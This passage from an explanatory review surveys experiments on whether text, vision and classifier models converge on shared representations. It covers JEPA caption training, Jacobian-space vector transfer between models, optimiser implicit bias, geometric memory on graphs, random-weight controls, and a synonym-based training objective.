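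With 900 million samples, the 109-million-parameter JEPA scored 0.184, averaged over three training runs. Qwen2.5-72B, the best language model tested, has about 660 times as many parameters and scored 0.154. A fourth JEPA run with a different setting scored only 0.121, and including it lowers the average to 0.168, which is still higher than Qwen's score. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA trained on good views.

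These scores come from the same 1,024 pairs that Koepke and colleagues criticised, so they mostly measure agreement on broad categories. The JEPA's lead over Qwen was larger on 5,000 photographs from another collection (0.161 to 0.108), but that set is still small by the standards of Koepke and colleagues' test.

### Where the visual information enters

Grouping captions by image does bring in visual information. People had to look at a photograph to write its five captions, and the grouping records that those captions describe the same scene. The network learns from this which differences in wording don't matter. Without the grouping, a text corpus doesn't show that "an orange bridge in the fog" and "the Golden Gate on a grey morning" describe one scene.

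In the web experiments, more visual information entered through the captions, because the model that wrote them uses an image encoder from CLIP, which learned by matching images to text. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with text-only paraphrases of the website's text, the JEPA's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. That is below the 0.071 that next-token prediction reached in the smaller experiment, although the next-token model had the advantage of the generated captions. So the claim that a text network can beat a 72-billion-parameter language model depends on captions written by a model that had access to the images.

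The comparison between the two objectives is more reliable because both used the same captions. It shows that a different objective can make much better use of information about which texts describe the same scene, but not that a JEPA could discover that information from ordinary text.

The results also give some support to next-token prediction at scale. Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to match a text model to a vision model without captioned images, by finding the rotation that best fits the overall shape of one set of points to the other. Balestriero and LeCun used it to match DINOv2 with Qwen3-8B, a language model, and then classified photographs by the nearest category name. They got 83.4 percent right in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10 percent. With their own small next-token model, they got 25.5 percent. A large enough language model can therefore arrange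 broad categories enough like a vision model does for a computer to match the two without captioned images. Koepke and colleagues caution that earlier successes of this kind used only small sets of categories.

### Carrying a word into an image

Similar arrangements could still have little to do with how the models work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested this by taking a vector from a language model trained only on text and adding it to the activations of a model that accepts images.

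They first needed to find a vector for each word. A small change to an activation in the middle of a network leads to some change in its final activations. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this relationship. Murphy and Brostow averaged it over many texts to get a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for the word $t$, then

$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. The collection of these vectors is the model's J-space. It describes what the activations do to the output, whereas the nearest-neighbour score only compares the activations themselves.

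The experiment had four steps:

1. They calculated the word vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained only on text.
2. They did the same for Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes both images and text. Its vectors were in the last layer of the part that processes images, where each activation belongs to a small patch of the picture.
3. They found the rotation that best fitted one set of vectors to the other, using 1,446 words. The names of the objects in the test weren't among them.
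4. They took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama, rotated it, and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog.

Qwen3-VL then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. In another version, the researchers used a picture of two dogs side by side and changed only the patches in one half. In 92 percent of the tests, the model named the new object for that half only. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked. Across full-sized images and four language models, the rotated vectors changed the answer to the intended object 87 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for Qwen3-VL's own vectors.

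Some of this effect is a push towards a particular answer regardless of the image. The model still output the new object's name 38 percent of the time when the photograph showed something unrelated to either word, and 26 percent of the time when the picture was plain grey. But the added vector changed more than the name. When the researchers asked about features such as the object's appearance without mentioning what it was, the answers fitted the new object for 74 percent of the questions, up from 6 percent without the vector.

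### More than word counts

As argued earlier, agreement between text and vision is evidence for entities over word statistics only if it exceeds what simple word vectors achieve. Murphy and Brostow tested this with GloVe, a set of fixed vectors built from counts of which words appear together. When rotated into Qwen3-VL, the GloVe vectors produced the intended object 51 percent of the time. Because GloVe has only 300 dimensions, they made the test fairer by limiting the language models' rotation to 300 dimensions, and it still succeeded 74 percent of the time.

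They found a smaller difference with SDXL, a model that generates images from text. Given the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and a rotated vector for "fish" minus "wardrobe", SDXL generated a fish. Across 60 pairs of objects, the new object appeared in 55 percent of the images made with the language models' vectors and 43 percent of those made with the GloVe vectors.

These results offer some support for both views. Word counts contain enough structure to change a model's description of a photograph about half the time, which is a notable success for the word-statistics view. Language models do considerably better, so they must have learned something that GloVe lacks. But they also trained on far more text, and their vectors may reflect richer statistics than counts of neighbouring words. The test with Qwen3-VL covered only 12 categories of everyday objects, and the one with SDXL covered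 40.

### Image classifiers that have never processed text

Qwen3-VL also contains a language model, which learned to name objects from images paired with text. Its word vectors come from tracing that language model's output back to the image patches. When Llama's vectors work there, part of the reason may be that the two language models have similar representations, and that the image part of Qwen3-VL learned to produce input its language model can use.

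For this reason, Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. These networks take a photograph and choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, each identified only by a number. Murphy and Brostow calculated a vector for each category the same way they had for each word. They then fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others.

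Adding a language model's rotated vector for a word to a classifier's activations raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold relative to the other categories. Adding a classifier's rotated vector for a category to a language model made the model more likely to produce the category's name. The average effect was positive for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model.

The transfer was far from complete. The rotated vectors had 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so a vector for one breed of dog might mostly represent dogs in general. Once the researchers removed this shared part, the right category ranked above all its relatives in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent by chance. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern,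 with good agreement on broad categories and much less on finer ones.

The classifiers had not learned from images alone either. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and people sorted the photographs into them. A classifier never processes the word "spaniel", but it is trained to separate spaniels from other dogs because English has a word for them. Language models and classifiers could therefore agree because human categories shape both the text and the labels, regardless of what can be learned from pixels alone. A vision model trained without labels is a better test.

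The method failed with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn without labels. Murphy and Brostow trained a simple classifier on top of these models and calculated its category vectors, but these matched the language models' vectors less well than vectors from networks with randomised layers did. Murphy and Brostow conclude that agreement in J-space seems to require training the whole network to produce meaningful categories or words. DINOv2's activations do resemble those of language models, as the nearest-neighbour scores show. So text and unlabelled images lead to partly similar arrangements of things, but models seem to share the directions that control their output only if they are trained with human words or categories.

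None of these experiments tests for a representation of a particular entity, like the bridge feature. The J-space study mostly used single-token words, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is several tokens. A comparable test would take the difference between a text-only model's vectors for two individual bridges, rotate it into the vision-language model's space, add it to that model's representation of a photograph of one bridge, and ask the model what year the bridge opened.

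## Objective, optimiser, architecture or data: which does the work?

Researchers can find out how much each part of training contributes by changing the objective, the optimiser, the architecture or the data while holding the others fixed. They can also build tasks in which the usual reasons for learning a shared structure, such as saving space, don't apply.

### What gradient descent adds to the objective

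Features for synonyms taken from an English sentence also worked in a Chinese one, so the concept must have the same direction in both. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that the next-token objective and gradient descent together give concepts consistent directions.

They model text as the product of yes-or-no concepts. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" makes it clear that the next word is about royalty but leaves the gender open, and gender then decides between "king" and "queen". If $f(x)$ is the model's vector for the context and $g(y)$ its vector for a token, the log odds of the two words are

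$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big).$$

Suppose the odds of "woman" against "man" equal the odds of "queen" against "king" in every context that leaves the gender open. Then the vector differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with all those context vectors, so the differences are equal in every direction the context vectors span. This resembles older explanations of why word vectors capture analogies. But the odds rarely match in real text. For example, a book about Elizabethan England makes "queen" much more likely than "king" without doing the same for "woman" and "man".

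Gradient descent provides another argument, which doesn't need matching odds:

1. Some contexts settle the gender. After "Her Majesty the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. Let $w_1$ be the vector for a context that settles it as female, $w_0$ the vector for one that settles it as male, and $v$ the difference "queen" minus "king".
2. To rule out the wrong word in both contexts, the model must make $w_1\cdot v$ large and positive and $w_0\cdot v$ large and negative. The part of the loss that depends on this pair is roughly $e^{-w_1\cdot v} + e^{w_0\cdot v}$.
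3. This loss approaches zero as $v$ grows, and many directions will do. If $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_0 = (0,1)$, then $v$ could grow along $(10,-1)$ or along $(1,-10)$. If "queen" minus "king" took one of these directions and "woman" minus "man" took the other, both pairs could reach a loss near zero, yet the cosine similarity between the differences would be only 0.2.
4. Gradient descent pushes harder on whichever part of $v$ is lagging, so the direction approaches $(1,-1)$. This is the max-margin direction, the one that separates the two contexts most widely for a given length of $v$. The same happens to every other pair of words that differ only in gender, so they all end up with the same direction.

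Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed context vectors. If training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two context vectors also comes to point in the same direction.

The objective by itself also leaves the angles between concepts undetermined. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$f\cdot g = (A^{-\top} f)\cdot(A g),$$

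so one can distort all the token vectors, compensate in the context vectors, and get exactly the same predictions. Parallel differences stay parallel under this change, but right angles may not survive. It could turn the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$ and $(0.9,1)$, which are 48 degrees apart. In LLaMA-2, however, directions for unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. Something other than the loss must favour this arrangement, and Jiang and colleagues attribute it to gradient descent.

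In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept were almost parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The alignment was much weaker in LLaMA-2, but the average difference between French sentences and their Spanish translations still aligned more closely with related contrasts between words than with unrelated ones.

The theorem covers only a simplified part of next-token training, with one concept at a time. A more serious limitation for the question about entities is its assumption that the context vector depends only on which concepts the context settles, so that two phrasings that settle the same concepts have the same vector. The theorem therefore helps explain why a property such as gender has one direction, but not why two names for the same bridge produce the same state.

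### Replacing the optimiser

Developers generally train large models with Adam or Muon instead of plain gradient descent, and these methods can lead to different solutions. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Adam also tends to maximise a margin, but it measures the length of a vector by its largest coordinate. If the contexts to separate are $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, gradient descent tends towards the direction $(2,1)$ and Adam towards $(1,1)$. With either method, every pair of words would get the same direction, which fits the similar pattern that Jiang and colleagues found when they used Adam in their simulations.

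Muon equalises the strength of the directions in each update to a weight matrix. In theory this gives Muon another kind of margin, though *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) questions whether the approximations in practical versions preserve it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Muon learns all features at the same time, whereas gradient descent learns simple ones first. If so, the optimiser may partly explain why, in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's results, broad categories such as animals and plants emerge before finer ones.

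The evidence on which optimiser produces better representations is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam led to richer features than stochastic gradient descent, which relied on simpler ones. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that features learned with Muon worked better than Adam's on corrupted images and text and on new tasks. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* found that, in a toy task with two kinds of input, a simplified Muon tended not to learn representations that generalise.

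*Nexus* (2026) has the most useful comparison for large language models because it matches checkpoints by pretraining loss, so neither optimiser gains an advantage simply by reaching a lower loss. The results for Adam and Muon on downstream tasks almost completely overlapped. However, two models can do equally well on these tasks with different internal states. A direct test would train the same network on the same text with each optimiser, stop at the same loss, and check whether two names for one entity produce similar internal states in each trained network.

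### A map that nothing seems to require

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that networks learn an overall structure even when it saves almost no space. This weakens saving space as an explanation for why a model would store a fact once for several languages.

They trained networks on path-star graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead from a central node. Each node is a token. In the simplest version of the experiment, each training example gives the model one node, and the model must predict a neighbouring one. They included each link in both directions because models trained on large graphs otherwise showed the reversal curse. The last node of a path never appears in the same example as the path's first node after the centre.

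A network could memorise these links in two ways. If $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for node $u$, the score for $v$ as its neighbour could be

$$\Phi(v)^\top W\,\Phi(u) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Phi(v)\cdot\Phi(u).$$

In the version on the left, the vectors can be random, and the matrix $W$ works as a lookup table of links. In the version on the right, the vectors themselves must reflect the graph, with connected nodes close together. The paper calls the first associative memory and the second geometric memory.

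The trained networks' representations were largely geometric. The two ends of a path had more similar vectors than the ends of different paths, although training had never linked the two ends of a path directly. This was true of transformers and of Mamba, an architecture without attention. On small graphs, similar geometry formed even in a simple three-layer network.

The models could also use the map. In another version, the researchers trained them on the links and on examples of finding a path's first node from its end. On paths missing from those examples, accuracy reached 100 percent in some of the graphs, which had up to 50,000 nodes. With a lookup table, the model would have had to work back along as many as ten links without any training on the intermediate steps. If the map places the ends of each path close together, the model only has to find the nearest candidate.

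Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations for the map and found evidence against each.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The task requires the model to follow whole paths | The map also forms when the model trains only on single links |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | With random vectors that training can't change, the same networks can memorise small graphs as a lookup table |
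| Gradient descent finds the map more easily | On small graphs, a lookup table forms in about 2 steps and the map in about 100 |
| The map is a more compact description | For sparse graphs such as these, a lookup table is at most about twice as complex |

The last row makes the result surprising. A path-star graph with 50,000 nodes has 49,999 links, so listing the links takes about as much space as giving every node a position. Sharing facts between languages can save space because separate records would repeat one another, but here the network has no such redundancy to remove. The map also forms without dropout or a penalty on large weights, two common ways to limit memorisation.

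To explore what could cause the map, the researchers studied a network with only an embedding layer and an unembedding layer that share the same weights. The network can't hold an ordinary lookup table. Its vectors settled into the leading eigenvectors of the graph, the patterns that vary most slowly from node to node. These patterns describe distant connections better than direct ones. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 2 and another has 1, the first is twice as strong in the table of direct links but 32 times as strong in the table of five-step routes.

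This resembles the explanation for the circle of months, except that there the weaker patterns disappear because the word vectors have too few dimensions to hold them. In Noroozadeh and colleagues' network, the vectors had 100 dimensions, many more than the graph had nodes, so they had room for every pattern. With the ordinary next-token loss, the weaker patterns faded anyway, and the gradient on the remaining ones fell to zero. The researchers have only a partial proof of this and haven't explained why deeper networks, which could use a lookup table, still form a map.

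In such a map, the leading eigenvectors generally give the same values to two nodes with the same neighbours. If documents linked two nicknames for a bridge to the same city, colour and year, we'd expect their vectors to be close even if no document used both. This prediction is untested, because the graphs contained no aliases. Shared neighbours also wouldn't connect an English name with a Japanese one if the first had only English words as neighbours and the second only Japanese words.

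*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a vector might contain. The researchers trained small transformers to predict randomly chosen facts about a set of subjects, such as people. The vector for each subject was approximately the sum of vectors for its properties, and the MLP layer selected the property needed to answer the question. When the researchers gave the subjects vectors that encoded entirely new facts and left the MLP layer unchanged, the model answered questions about those facts without further training, so the MLP layer hadn't memorised the original facts.

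The required length of these vectors grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so squaring that number doubles the length. The total number of parameters is still about the same as in a lookup table, because each subject needs its own vector. This is close to the account in which the model gathers everything it knows about an entity in the activations for its name. But every subject here has its own token, so the tokenizer has already determined which mentions refer to the same subject.

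### Networks that have learned nothing

Some of the structure researchers find could come from the architecture, as Rofin and colleagues showed for features that aren't needed to predict the next token. A network with random weights shows what the architecture does before any learning.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They measured how similarly two models represent the questions with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations for the same questions, with the average activation subtracted, then

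$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated.

Pairs of trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained pairs. The trained models' nearest neighbours also overlapped less, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture and that training makes them less alike.

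CKA gives most weight to the features with the highest variance. Suppose two models share one feature with a variance of 9, and each has ten other features with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. Their CKA score is 81/91, or 0.89, although they share only one feature out of 11. In untrained networks, the shared feature might be which of the four question sets a question comes from, since the sets differ in format and vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour result makes it less likely that CKA alone explains the similarity, but two questions with many words in common could also be neighbours in any untrained transformer.

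Usama and Chang also don't say which layer they used for the untrained models' score of 0.864. They report a higher score, 0.944, for the middle layers of trained models, so the conclusion that training makes models less alike may not hold in those layers, where other studies find the most sharing.

Their other results give more reason not to treat similarity as understanding. The trained models were more similar on questions that at most four of them answered correctly (0.897) than on those that at least ten answered correctly (0.830), although the pattern was reversed for mathematics questions. Four base models also had more similar activations on the questions they failed, so instruction tuning doesn't explain the result.

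Nothing in an untrained transformer would make its activations for two names similar if the names share no tokens. It assigns random vectors to "bridge" and 橋, and mixing those vectors with others adds no information about the words' shared meaning. For example, the correlation between English and Finnish was far lower in Leino and Tiedemann's untrained model than in their trained ones. The architecture can therefore explain why two models represent sentences with similar words in similar ways, but not why one model represents translations similarly.

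### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

The same control weakens some of the evidence from sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from versions with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. Features from trained and random networks often got similar scores, especially in the larger models.

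The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that a random network produces describable features because each word always enters it as the same vector. The network passes on traces of that vector, and the autoencoder finds them. A feature for the word "bridge" can therefore be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about bridges.

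Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only slight similarity between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomised one.

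Untrained networks don't always match trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that these scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers in an earlier study, and that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

The control therefore undermines only some claims about features. A clear description of what activates a feature is weak evidence that the model learned it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much harder to explain without learning, because it responds to the bridge's name in several scripts and to a photograph of it.

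### Changing the objective

Researchers can test what the objective contributes by training on the same text with a different loss. Balestriero and LeCun found that models trained to match different captions of the same photograph agreed better with image models than models trained to predict the captions' tokens did. Their loss replaced next-token prediction entirely, whereas other losses are used alongside it.

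*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second task to next-token prediction, in which the model predicts its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. This encourages the model to keep everything it needs in a single state that changes consistently. It led to more compressed representations and better planning than ordinary next-token training. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models failed at something similar, often treating two routes to the same intersection differently. Teoh and colleagues argue that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee compact states, and their results suggest that it doesn't fully produce them in practice either.

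*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) changes what counts as a correct prediction. In one example, "safety" follows "practice the following sun". Before training, the model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32 percent each. Next-token prediction rewards only "safety" here and lowers the probability of "protection", though both make sense. This matters less over a large corpus, because other writers choose "protection" in similar places, and a perfect predictor would match how often people use each word.

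The researchers made a list of 9,061 concepts, each a group of words that can replace one another in some contexts. They divided each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to, giving the probability of a concept $c$ as

$$p(c) = \sum_v \omega_{vc}\,p(v),$$

where $\omega_{vc}$ is the share of token $v$'s probability that goes to $c$. They then added the term $-\sum_c q(c)\log p(c)$ to the loss at selected positions, where $q$ is a target based on the actual word and its synonyms in that sentence. Another term kept the model's predictions elsewhere close to the original ones.

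They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way and compared them with models trained on the same text in the same order without the concept term. Another control kept the concept term but took the synonyms from unrelated positions. The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model on new text. The probabilities are geometric means at positions where the concept term would apply. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives the correct token, so lower is better.

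| Training | Actual word's synonyms | Perplexity on all text |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.216% | 17.85 |
| With unrelated synonyms | 0.313% | 19.88 |
| With correct synonyms | 0.464% | 19.31 |

The concept term more than doubled the probability of the synonyms but made predictions slightly worse overall. About 40 percent of the increase also occurred with unrelated synonyms, so some of it has nothing to do with meaning.

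The effect on the representations was smaller. Zheng and Shani trained simple classifiers on the final-layer activations to recognise sentiment, emotion and toxic language. With the concept term, average scores were 0.46 to 1.01 points higher than with next-token prediction alone. The gain was consistent across the nine models, but it may not come from grouping synonyms. When they only gave the actual word extra weight at the same positions, the models did about as well on the later tasks.

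The experiment also provides little evidence about entities. The words for which the researchers found no synonyms were mostly names, codes and specialised terms, so the new objective rarely applied to names. All nine models had finished pretraining and instruction tuning before the experiment. The synonyms came from a dictionary database and other language models, so the new loss added information as well as changing the objective.

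### The causes side by side

The objective, optimiser, architecture and data interact, so no experiment can assign each a fixed share of the effect. In Ma and colleagues' example, the optimiser's bias towards simple weights discouraged a link between two people until the data also mapped each name to itself. With the same objective, optimiser and architecture, the data can also lead a model to represent two languages separately if the language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer.

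| Cause | Experiment that isolates it | Result | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Jiang and colleagues analyse which solution gradient descent chooses when many fit the objective | Each concept gets a consistent direction | Phrasings that settle the same concepts share a vector by assumption |
| Optimiser | *Nexus* compares Adam and Muon at equal pretraining loss | Almost the same results on later tasks | Similar results can hide different internal states |
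| Objective and optimiser, without pressure to save space | Noroozizadeh and colleagues train on single links of a graph | A map of the whole graph forms, though a lookup table would do | The loss and gradient descent act together, and every node has its own token |
| Architecture | Usama and Chang compare trained and untrained models | Untrained models are more alike (0.864 against 0.612) | Shared wording may raise the scores, and the layers may differ |
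| Architecture | Heap and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on random networks | Many features are easy to describe, but most respond to one or a few tokens | The scores don't measure how abstract a feature is |
| Objective | Zheng and Shani add a reward for synonyms on the same text | Synonyms become more likely, and final-layer activations improve slightly | The synonyms add information, and extra weight on the actual word helps about as much |
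| Data | Blum and colleagues vary the text in two artificial languages | Recall across languages ranges from 40 to 100 percent | Names have the same spelling in both languages |
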